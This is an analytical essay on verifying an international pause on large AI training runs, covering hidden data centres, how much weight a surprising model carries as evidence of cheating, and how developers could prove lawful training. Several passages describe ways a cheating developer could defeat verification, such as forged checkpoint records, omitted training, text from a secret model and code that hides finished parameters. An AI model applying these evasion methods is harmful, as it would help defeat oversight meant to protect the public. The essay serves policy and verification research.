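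Past behaviour offers some evidence of how likely a rival is to break a pause. Epoch AI found indictments and press reports of smuggled chips with about a quarter as much computing power as the chips China had bought legally or made itself. This shows that smuggling on that scale happens, but the smugglers broke American rules that China had never accepted. The Soviet Union is a closer precedent, because it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. But one violation does not show how often states cheat, and nobody has counted how often they kept similar promises when they could have cheated.

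People also disagree about motive. One commenter on a proposed deal argued that governments frightened enough of AI to sign a strict agreement would be too frightened to break it. Another replied that a somewhat stronger model would still give either side power over the other, no matter how dangerous both believed AI to be. The prior probability of a breach also depends on opportunity, for which analysts have some figures.

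### How large a hidden training run could be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews how well inspectors could find undeclared data centres. It concludes that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) if their owners do not try to hide them. One automatic satellite-image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its test and missed every smaller one. If owners do try to hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

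Records of chip sales give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. They caution that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

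At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14 operations per second) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about three quarters of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. It is 34 times a limit of 10^25 FLOP and 340 times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A site with 10,000 chips would exceed the draft treaty's limit in about three days.

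A higher limit would be easier to enforce. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid only runs above 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would need almost ten months to reach that limit, and one with 10,000 chips would need eight years. But a higher limit allows much more dangerous models. Scher and colleagues chose a low one because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

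The size of the hidden site affects the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. Under a limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a site with 10,000 chips could exceed the limit by only about 13% in 100 days. The resulting model would hardly differ from a lawful one, so its quality would be almost no evidence either way.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, an agreement in which the United States and China would make AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, the two countries reach the deal in 2029. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its own part of the plan competently.

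The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range of 0.1% to 1.4% is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's middle estimate was about 1.5 million, enough for 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The same percentages of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 20,000 to 280,000, which overlaps with the sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out.

Some readers found the estimate alarming, and one objected that 1.5 million H100-equivalents might be enough to build superintelligence in secret, especially if the hidden project rediscovered the methods that everyone else had given up. Members of the group answered that the figure leaves out the chance that someone discovers the project later. They also argued that a hidden project would progress slowly because it would have only about a quarter of 1% of the world's hardware, in the version of the scenario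 that includes one. They admit that their team disagreed about the estimate and that further work could improve it a good deal.

Other critics think hidden projects are less of a threat. One put the chance that spies would uncover a project with 100,000 chips at over 70%, but that estimate assumes a stricter plan that also dismantles the chip industry. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep secret a training run spread over many sites once investigators combined several methods. MIRI has a stake in showing that governments could enforce the treaty it drafted.

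These estimates describe what a cheater could do, so a prior must also account for how likely a government is to try. They do rule out the argument that a hidden run is impossible because somebody would have seen it. The AI Futures Project's range also covers exactly the cases in which a new model might matter most as evidence, because the United States would have only ambiguous evidence of the diversion.

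### Evidence from outside the model

Analysts can multiply the likelihood ratios of separate pieces of evidence, such as a surprising model and a second sign of a breach, if the pieces are independent. Independence here means that, among rivals who comply, those with a surprising model are no more likely than others to show the second sign, and that the same is true among rivals who cheat.

Suppose satellites find an undeclared data centre running at full power, which is ten times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it is not. The probability of cheating rises from the worked example's 21% to 72%. If an employee then comes forward with documents that are also ten times as likely under cheating, it rises to 96%. The data centre and the documents would have brought the probability to 84% without the new model, so the model contributes much less than either of them.

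Several kinds of evidence of a breach do not depend on the model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how its analysts estimate a data center's capacity from building permits, hardware specifications and the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. These estimates indicate how much computation a site could do, but not what computation it did.

Spending and staff may be better evidence of a hidden project than a released model. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest following payments for chips and other components, because a hidden project would be very expensive. They also propose tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts able to contribute to advanced AI or chipmaking. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds interviews with researchers and people close to them,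 and secure channels for whistleblowers. A whistleblower who worked on a training run could be especially valuable, because they may know its size and date, which outsiders cannot work out from the finished model.

A search that finds nothing should lower the probability, and a better search should lower it more. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), nuclear safeguards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. If a search for data centres had the same chance of finding a hidden site and found nothing, the 21% would fall to about 3%. If it had only a 30% chance, the probability would fall only to 16%. For well-hidden sites below 100,000 H100-equivalents, nobody has shown that a search would have a much better chance than 30%.

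Repeated tests of the same model add little evidence of a breach, though analysts can easily mistake them for independent evidence. Suppose the probability of cheating starts at 5%, and three government institutes each report a capability jump that they consider five times as likely if the rival cheated as if it complied. One report raises the probability to about 21%. Multiplying the three ratios gives 125, which would raise it to 87%. But all three institutes would have measured the same jump if the laboratory had found a better training method. Their agreement mostly rules out measurement error, so the probability should stay close to 21%.

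A second strong model from the same laboratory is also weaker evidence of a breach than the first, because a laboratory that made the first jump through a lawful discovery will use that discovery again. If analysts initially consider a 10% and a 40% rate of lawful jumps equally likely, after one jump they should give the 40% rate an 80% probability, assuming the laboratory complied. The second jump then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

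Estimates of a country's hardware can lead to the same mistake. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* introduces two methods, counting the chips China has obtained and calculating how many it must have needed to train and run its models. The chip count is independent evidence about a new model, but the second method relies partly on the models themselves. An official who concluded from a strong model that China must have more chips, and then cited those chips as confirmation that the model came from a hidden run, would be reasoning in a circle.

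Even the chip count may not be fully independent evidence, because a laboratory that lawfully acquires more hardware can run more experiments and find better methods. New data centres and better models may therefore appear together without any breach.

### How sure a government should be before it acts

A government that suspects a breach can respond with anything from a question to war. In September 2026 a former Obama administration official urged the United States to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching human-level AI, according to Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026). The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would permit sabotage and military action as a last resort if there were "credible evidence" that a party was developing superintelligence.

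Let H be the harm a response does if the rival complied, and B the benefit it brings if the rival cheated. The response is worth making when the probability of a breach is above H/(H + B). Again with illustrative values and a prior of 5%:

| Response | H compared with B | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions or an inspection | One ninth | 10% | 2.1 |
| Sanctions | Equal | 50% | 19 |
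| Military strike | Nine times | 90% | 171 |

The model in the worked example, with its likelihood ratio of 5, would justify an inspection but not sanctions. If lawful developers make such jumps 40% of the time, the model would not justify even an inspection. A model alone would justify sanctions only if lawful developers made such a jump less than 2.6% of the time, and a military strike only if they did so less than 0.3% of the time. Analysts could not defend estimates that small when they cannot agree whether efficiency grows threefold or thirtyfold a year.

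Governments would struggle to choose a response calmly in the week after a shocking release, so the parties would do better to agree in advance how much a new model counts as evidence. They could treat it as proof of a breach, as a presumption that the accused must rebut, as grounds for questions or an inspection, or as no evidence at all. The table applies each rule to the 1,000 laboratories of the worked example. It assumes that 80% of wrongly suspected laboratories can clear themselves, that 20% of cheaters can falsely do the same, and that an inspection detects 60% of hidden runs and never produces a false positive.

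| What a surprising model counts as | Breaches found | Breaches missed | Compliant laboratories condemned | Compliant laboratories investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 25 | 25 | 95 | 0 |
| A presumption | 20 | 30 | 19 | 95 |
| Grounds for questions or an inspection | 15 | 35 | 0 | 95 |
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If cheaters released their models a quarter as often, the breaches found would fall from 25, 20 and 15 to about 6, 5 and 4. The number of innocent laboratories under suspicion would stay the same.

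### Treating the model as proof

This rule gives a quick verdict, which a cheater could not delay by claiming to have discovered a better method. It is the natural rule for a capability limit, where the demonstration can itself be the breach. It also makes some sense under the draft treaty, which restricts both large training runs and research on better methods. A model too capable to have been built with the old methods would usually mean that its developer had broken one of those two restrictions.

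Even so, Scher and colleagues do not propose finding anyone in breach on the basis of a released model. The rule of treating such a model as proof is wrong if the pause limits only compute, because better algorithms may let a compliant run achieve what the limit was meant to prevent, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. In the worked example, applying the rule would lead to findings against 25 guilty laboratories and 95 innocent ones. If lawful jumps are 40% likely, the number of innocent laboratories rises to 380.

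If governments treated a surprisingly capable model as evidence of a breach, lawful developers would soon start hiding their breakthroughs or releasing deliberately weakened models, and cheaters would do the same. Foreign governments would then learn less from public models than they do now. Fewer published breakthroughs might help anyone who wants to slow research on algorithms, but laboratories could still use their discoveries in private.

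Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the parties agree on warning signs, such as rapid progress towards dangerous biological or hacking skills or an unusual rise in computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified work, and nobody would have to prove cheating. A false alarm would cause some delay but would not wrongly accuse a country of cheating. However, a developer that reached the trigger through better methods would also have to slow down, so it would still have a reason to keep good results secret.

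### A presumption that the accused must rebut

The developer has the training records, the data and the staff who did the work, while its accusers have only the model. It can establish whether the model breached the pause far more easily than they can, which is a good reason to require it to explain how the model was trained. That requirement would also give developers a strong incentive to keep careful records of lawful training from the start.

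The draft treaty applies a rule like this to hardware. If inspectors cannot confirm that monitored chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off. But Scher and colleagues do not extend the rule to models. The two cases differ because owners can switch their chips back on once inspectors are satisfied, whereas a developer that could not clear itself of suspicion over a past training run would be found guilty of a breach.

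Legal presumptions usually rest on something that is probably true, but the probability of a hidden run is only 21%, so most of the laboratories that had to defend themselves would be innocent. Some of these innocent laboratories would fail to clear themselves because they had lost records or could not disclose them without revealing trade secrets or military work. A rival could also make accusations to see those secrets.

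Iraq shows how badly such a rule can go wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction under inspection. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed its failure to cooperate with inspectors, as a precedent for enforcement. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, suspecting that Iraq still had such weapons. The suspicion was reasonable because Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, but American investigators later concluded that it had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991.

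A presumption can also form without anyone adopting it as a rule. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* recounts that Western commentators responded to R1 by wondering how DeepSeek had been so successful, and that reports of illegitimate methods soon followed. The institute, which campaigns for a harder line on China, does not argue that a surprising model should shift the burden of proof. But in 2025 many people expected DeepSeek to explain itself, although it had published more about its training than its American competitors.

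### Grounds for questions or an inspection

Formal questions impose little burden, so even a fairly low probability of a breach justifies asking them. Under the draft treaty, a country that received a formal question would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the other side could ask for a challenge inspection, which requires "credible information" about dangerous activity. The inspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the decision. Daley also calls for a rapid challenge process with graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other side's market.

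Neither proposal specifies how much weight a new model should carry as evidence. The treaty's article on inspections does not specify whether a surprising model counts as credible information, and Daley does not discuss released models as a trigger. Both proposals are compatible with using a model as a trigger, and they are the nearest thing to a published defence of the rule.

The number of inspections would probably be manageable. If a country's laboratories released 20 notable models a year and 10% of lawful models made a suspicious jump, the country would face about two needless inspections a year. If 40% did, it would face about eight. The draft treaty allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country.

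A larger problem is that the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The draft requires the agreement's Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and at first those two countries would be the council's only members. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve searches instead.

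Inspectors would also have to find where the model was trained. They could tell from the model which laboratory to question but not where the training took place, and a hidden data centre might be hundreds of kilometres from the laboratory's offices. They would have to rely on records, interviews and the outside evidence described above, so the 60% success rate in the table may be too high.

Daley describes how the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a similar arrangement in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. According to Daley, each number reflected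 how much uncertainty a government would accept rather than a technical calculation. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy.

A demand for an inspection can itself end an agreement. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, acting partly on other countries' intelligence, asked for a special inspection of suspected nuclear sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Parties to a pause could reduce this risk by making inspections routine, so that a visit after a surprising release would not amount to an accusation.

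This rule does less harm to research than a presumption of breach would, because a laboratory that publishes a breakthrough risks only some questions and a visit. But it still puts laboratories that publish at a small disadvantage, because one that never releases anything would never trigger an inquiry unless the parties also allowed questions about unusual silence.

### Ignoring the model

If lawful progress is fast and cheaters keep their models secret, the likelihood ratio may be close to 1 or lower, as in the last row of the first table. Public models would then waste investigators' time and give each side an excuse for accusations it already wanted to make. A promise to disregard them would let laboratories publish freely and help outsiders learn how fast lawful methods are improving. Inspectors could concentrate on chips, power and staff, which bear directly on what a compute limit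 forbids.

No one seems to have defended this rule openly, but much of the work on verification comes close to following it. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the detection methods in eight proposals into eight categories, from satellite images to monitoring where researchers work, and none of the categories covers studying a rival's released models. They do not explain the omission, and they leave open what should trigger a response to a suspected violation.

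A rule to disregard new models as evidence would miss every breach that other evidence does not reveal. That could be serious if a cheater built a site too small for satellites to detect reliably and then released the model it trained there. The rule would also be hard to keep, because intelligence agencies would go on testing foreign models, and a president who heard that a rival's new system was years ahead of expectations would not ignore the news just because a treaty said to. More realistically, the parties could promise not to cite a model as evidence in a formal complaint, but leave their agencies free to use it in deciding where else to look.

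## How an accused developer could show that its training was lawful

A laboratory under suspicion may want to clear itself, whether or not the agreement presumes it guilty. It can describe its method in writing, open its training records, let inspectors repeat parts of the run, or train the model again while they watch. The evidence generally gets stronger in that order, and the developer has to reveal more. For a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, at $2 per GPU-hour, the checks would cost roughly this much:

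| Evidence | What the developer hands over | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Written account | A description of the model, data and method | None |
| Training records | Data, code, settings and saved versions of the model | 36,000 GPU-hours ($72,000) |
| Repeating 1% of the run | The same files, with instructions for running them | 28,000 GPU-hours ($56,000) |
| Repeating the whole run | Everything needed to train the model from scratch | 2.8 million GPU-hours ($5.6 million) |

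### A written account

If an accused developer describes its training method in writing, other laboratories can test the method on small models, as several did with DeepSeek's R1. But inspectors can check only whether the numbers in the account are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. DeepSeek's report on V3 has the same limitation.

Asking the developer detailed questions may not reveal much more. In 2026 METR questioned Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, recalls that each question needed an obvious link to that risk, so METR could not just ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what to redact. A developer facing a formal complaint would presumably be more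 guarded than these companies, which nobody had accused of breaking a treaty.

A written account also reveals a lot while proving little. A paragraph may be enough to describe a new training technique, and a rival can use the technique without knowing whether the rest of the account is true.

### Checking the training records

Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed using them to prove who had trained a model. The owner would produce the series of checkpoints, and a checker would repeat the training between a few neighbouring pairs. The scheme was meant to stop thieves from faking this record for less than the cost of training the model. Other researchers soon found ways to defeat it, and a government hiding a treaty violation might be willing to spend far more than a thief.

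Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to international agreements. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then developed tests for forged records. Put together, their proposals would work roughly like this:

1. The developer calculates a hash of its code, settings, data and checkpoints and gives the hashes to the other side, if possible while training is still under way. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that does not reveal a file's contents but changes completely if anyone alters the file.
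2. After an accusation, the developer produces the files, and inspectors confirm that they match the hashes.
3. Inspectors check that training started from random numbers. The developer must derive these numbers, and the order of the training data, from the data itself, so that it cannot pick a convenient starting point.
4. They test whether each checkpoint remembers the text it has supposedly just seen, since models retain recent training text best.
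5. They measure how far the parameters moved between checkpoints and look for sudden jumps.
6. They repeat the training between some pairs of checkpoints and compare the results with the saved versions.
7. They work out the training compute from the model's size and the number of tokens, and compare it with the limit.

The memory tests and related checks add about 1.3% to the compute needed for training, because inspectors need to examine only 1% of the data. Choi and colleagues tried them mainly on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Training that model took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/150,000 of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. Encouragingly, the memory effect was clearer in a model with a billion parameters, but nobody has shown that the tests would catch a determined forger at the scale of V3.

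A developer hiding a breach needs a record that shows less computation than it used. It could join a small lawful run to the last part of a hidden one. When Choi and colleagues simulated this, the parameters jumped at the join, and later checkpoints had not memorized the earlier data. They also tried smoothing the jump with invented checkpoints, but these failed the memorization test.

Extra training that the developer leaves out of the record is harder to find, because inspectors cannot test a model's memory of text they have never seen. Repeating the affected part of the run exposed it, even when the extra text came from a different source and added only 5% to the data for that part. A modest addition in a few places would probably go undetected. Such additions matter less for a compute limit than for copyright or hidden backdoors, because a developer would have to leave out two thirds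 of its training to pass off a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP as one of 10^25.

Shavit also describes how a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Requiring every run to start from random weights would prevent this, but it would also rule out lawful fine-tuning of older models. An agreement that allowed fine-tuning would need records of the whole chain of runs and their total computation.

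The most serious gap is in reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues' scheme requires the developer to fix its data before training, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its data as it learns. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, so the records would be weakest for the stage that produced the surprising jump. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors could check how the model generated the data, but lists this among the problems that need more work.

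### Repeating part of the run

The number of segments inspectors need to repeat depends on how the developer cheated. If half the segments in a record are false, ten random checks will find at least one false segment 99.9% of the time. If the record has 1,000 segments and the only false one is the join between two runs glued together, ten random checks will find it 1% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, and inspectors could then repeat the segments that look odd.

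Even an honest developer's segment may not come out exactly the same when rerun. Computers round numbers after each addition, and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. Badash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hawkeye* that the small differences can accumulate until the repeated run produces a different model. Inspectors can allow for this by accepting an approximate match, but that could also let some cheating go undetected.

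*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 1.6 billion parameters from the company Gensyn. Anyone can repeat any step of its pre-training on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get exactly the same result. Gensyn made this possible by fixing the random numbers and the order of the data, and by making all the hardware add numbers in the same order, which slowed the computation somewhat. One person could not repeat the whole run on a home computer, but many people could each check a step. Gensyn also published all its data and code, which an accused laboratory would be reluctant to do.

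Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, studied how to choose which training steps to repeat. In their system, the developer seals its records before it learns which steps the auditor will check. If five steps in a run of 200 are false, ten random checks have only a 23% chance of picking a false one. Concentrating on steps with unusual reported values cut the auditor's time by 49% in one test and 67% in another, but took 38% longer than random checks when the developer had skipped steps without leaving unusual values. A cheater who knows the strategy would choose that kind of forgery. The system handles only fine-tuning, and the largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion.

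Even an exact match does not prove that the training was honest. Baker and colleagues describe code that appears to train a model but copies in finished parameters hidden in the data. Inspectors who ran this code would get exactly the result in the record, so they also have to read the code and examine the data.

A genuine record of one run also doesn't rule out others. To show that it did not conduct a second, hidden run, a laboratory would have to account for nearly all the time on its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this approach compute accounting. At the speed of V3's chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8.2 million chip-hours. A laboratory with 10,000 such chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so it would have to account for at least 91% of them to rule out such a run. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it would have to account for more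 than 99%. It would also have to convince inspectors that it had no other chips.

### Repeating the whole run

In a full repetition, the developer retrains the model from scratch on monitored chips. Inspectors count the operations themselves, so they no longer depend on the developer's figures for tokens or GPU-hours.

Shavit rejected repeating the whole training run as a routine check, partly because it would double the cost of every run. That objection is weaker for a rare dispute between governments. Repeating a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $16 million at V3's speed and rental price, a small amount if it saved an agreement that both sides were keeping. The repeat would take 17 days on 20,000 chips.

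Unless the hardware and software are exactly reproducible, the second model will differ somewhat from the first, so the parties must decide how much less capable it may be. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a shortfall of 0.12 units corresponds to about half the training compute. If inspectors accept a difference that large, a laboratory that used twice the compute limit to train the first model could still pass.

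The developer could also cheat by secretly training a model, say with 10^26 FLOP, and using it to write training text for the observed run. The second model would seem extraordinarily efficient, although much of its ability would come from the hidden model's text. Inspectors would therefore have to trace the data as well as count operations. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could show where a sample of their text appears in public collections, or hand over the program that generated it.

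Even a genuine repetition shows only that a lawful method exists now, not that the developer used it originally. Suppose a laboratory breaks the limit in January, releases its model in March and is accused in April. Its best researchers then look for a method that needs less compute, perhaps with help from the illegal model. In September, the laboratory trains an equally capable model within the limit while inspectors watch.

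According to Choi and colleagues, a developer must prove two things about its training record. The record must be faithful, meaning that the training it describes produces the model, and unique, meaning that the developer could not have found a different record that leads to the same model. Repeating the training and matching only the original model's test scores proves neither, because many different training runs can reach the same scores.

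If a developer can repeat its result lawfully, suspicion should still fall. In the earlier example, a surprising model raised the probability of a hidden run from 5% to 21%. If 80% of compliant laboratories but only 20% of cheaters could repeat their result lawfully, a success would lower that probability to about 6%. If 60% of cheaters could do so, because better methods are easy to find once someone looks for them, the probability would fall only to 16%.

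To connect the lawful method to the original model, the developer needs records it sealed during the original run. The laboratory in the example could not have sealed a hash in January for a method it discovered in September. If repeating the training from sealed records reproduced the released model bit for bit, the main remaining doubts would be about malicious code, other hidden runs and where the data came from. A developer can't create such records after an accusation, so it would have to start keeping them when the pause begins.

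### Verification in late 2026

In November 2026 a group of Chinese and Western researchers set out three approaches to verification that could complement each other: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Amodei proposes a form of oversight in which embedded evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. An evaluator who watches a run as it happens does not have to reconstruct it later. Anthropic has committed to such access, and METR's 11 weeks there were an early trial. But METR had to omit most of its best evidence from its published conclusions. China would have to take an American evaluator's word for the omitted evidence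 or send its own people into Anthropic, which the US government would be unlikely to allow.

The proof-based approach includes sealed records, repeated segments and zero-knowledge proofs. Zero-knowledge proofs use cryptography to show that a computation took place without revealing its inputs. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, writes that cryptography can already prove events to outsiders without giving away a model's weights or data. That is true for some computations, but training a large model requires an enormous amount of computation. Choi and colleagues considered such methods far too slow in 2023. The more recent systems that Xia and colleagues review are for fine-tuning that changes only a small share of a model's parameters.

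Infrastructure-based verification would use the chips and data centres. Baker and colleagues discuss security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. They expect cheaters could get around all of these until researchers make substantial progress. Amodo is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

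The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded in July 2025 that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The 2026 pilots are still very small compared with the clusters that train leading models. If a pause began tomorrow, an accused developer would have to rely mostly on documents, interviews and an observed repetition of its training.

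### Clearing a developer without spreading its method

The main objection to all these proofs is that an innocent developer may have to reveal how it became so efficient. Suppose it has found a way to train models with a third of the usual compute. Once others learn the method, every laboratory can train with three times the effective compute without exceeding the limit. A limit set 50 times below the old frontier would then be only about 17 times below it in effective compute. If efficiency otherwise grows threefold a year, the disclosure brings laboratories a year closer to matching the old frontier within the limit. Any hidden training run would also have three times the effective compute.

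The developer may also have trade secrets and military work to protect. Daley compares AI data centres to biotechnology plants, where the same fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors checking for the forbidden use will also learn about the lawful ones. They may also keep what they collect and analyse it years later with better AI. Daley expects a vicious circle in which governments restrict access because they fear spying, and the resulting uncertainty leads the other side to demand more access.

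Inspectors could check a developer's secrets without taking them away. Shavit suggested using a cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer would bring its files there, the agreed tests would run, and only the results would leave. But each government may distrust chips that the other could have tampered with.

*If you can't trust then verify* explains a newer design by Naci Cankaya that tries to avoid shared chips. Each side uses its own computers in a sealed room inside the data centre, and the computers communicate only through light signals that both sides can record. The inspecting side can examine the model and data in the room, but its computer may send out only a signed verdict, which the developer checks for hidden information. If inspectors find no violation in 300 random checks, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the activity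 breaks the rules.

Cankaya designed the system for finished models answering questions, where each answer is a small job that a computer can quickly repeat. In training, thousands of chips depend on one another, and repeating a segment could occupy the whole data centre. The system might work better with newer training methods in which separate groups of chips exchange results only occasionally. The design is still a proposal, and much of it has yet to be built.

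Even if inspectors work in a perfectly sealed room, announcing that a surprisingly capable model was lawful reveals to every other laboratory that a large gain in efficiency is possible. Competitors can estimate the size of the gain from the model's test scores and the compute limit, and they will know that it is worth looking for.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends "total research transparency", in which nearly all code, algorithms and experiments at declared research data centres would be public. Model weights and some of the data would stay secret. An accusation about a declared run would then be easy to settle, because the accusers could have watched the run and examined its method. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, because their competitors could use them at once.

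The AI Futures Project accepts that methods would probably reach hidden projects under its plan. Its very rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% if auditors filtered what left the data centres, and 14% if researchers had to stay inside and could not communicate with anyone. It still prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about hidden projects. To limit the damage from leaks, it would try to prevent the development of new algorithms. A pause that limited only compute would lack this safeguard, so its negotiators would have to lower the compute limit whenever a major new method became public.

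Cotra, whose work at METR involves getting information from AI companies, thinks total transparency would make compliance with agreed standards almost trivial to check. But Cotra also thinks it would be very hard to achieve, since the companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. For a disputed model, that probably means confidential inspection, which depends on unfinished technology. Full transparency would provide more complete proof, but only if governments had already agreed to share their most closely guarded secrets.

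### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

Governments have argued before about whether a rival exceeded a limit that they could measure only indirectly. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. American officials estimated the energy of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

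The waves themselves were easy to measure. The argument was about how to convert their magnitude into a yield. American scientists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, but the rock there is unusual. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the older, colder rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lets more of it through. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks larger from a distance. Seismologists later used approximately these formulas:

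Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log10(yield in kilotons)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

A test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons produces a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Applying the Nevada formula to the Kazakhstan reading would give about 460 kilotons, three times the limit. The US government corrected for the difference in geology, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. If it had subtracted 0.2 from the magnitude instead of the necessary 0.4, the same test would have looked like about 260 kilotons. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates.

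In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in September. At the Soviet test, the Americans buried a cable close to the bomb. The speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable gave the yield without any assumption about the rock between Kazakhstan and distant seismic stations. Those stations also recorded the explosion, so scientists could compare its magnitude with the yield measured at the site. The cable gave about 115 kilotons, and seismologists who used the larger correction for geology got almost the same result. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, with new rules that allowed measurements at the site of larger tests.

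### What a jointly observed training run could calibrate

Ho and colleagues' equation relating capability to training compute has the same form as the seismic formulas, with test scores in place of magnitude, training compute in place of yield, and algorithmic efficiency in place of geology. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 only with Llama 3.1 405B causes the same kind of error as using the Nevada formula in Kazakhstan.

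Inspectors could get the missing measurement by watching the developer train models, and these runs need not be as large as the disputed one. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and inspectors watch the developer train three small models with 10^23, 3 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Together these take 14% as much compute as one run at the limit. The results show how capable the developer's method is at each size and how fast capability rises with compute. If it rises at the average rate that Ho and colleagues found, and the disputed model is 0.3 units better than the largest of the three, the disputed model would have needed about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within the limit. If it is 0.5 units better, it would have needed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the limit. Some methods work better at larger scales, so inspectors would have to allow for error when estimating the disputed model's compute from the smaller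 runs.

Joint runs could also calibrate the inspectors' instruments, because both sides could compare the known number of operations with the readings from power meters and network taps. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP at V3's speed would use about 8 gigawatt-hours of electricity, assuming roughly one kilowatt per chip, including cooling. Both sides could also measure how much the results of an honestly reported segment vary when it is rerun on different chips, and use that variation to set the tolerance for later inspections.

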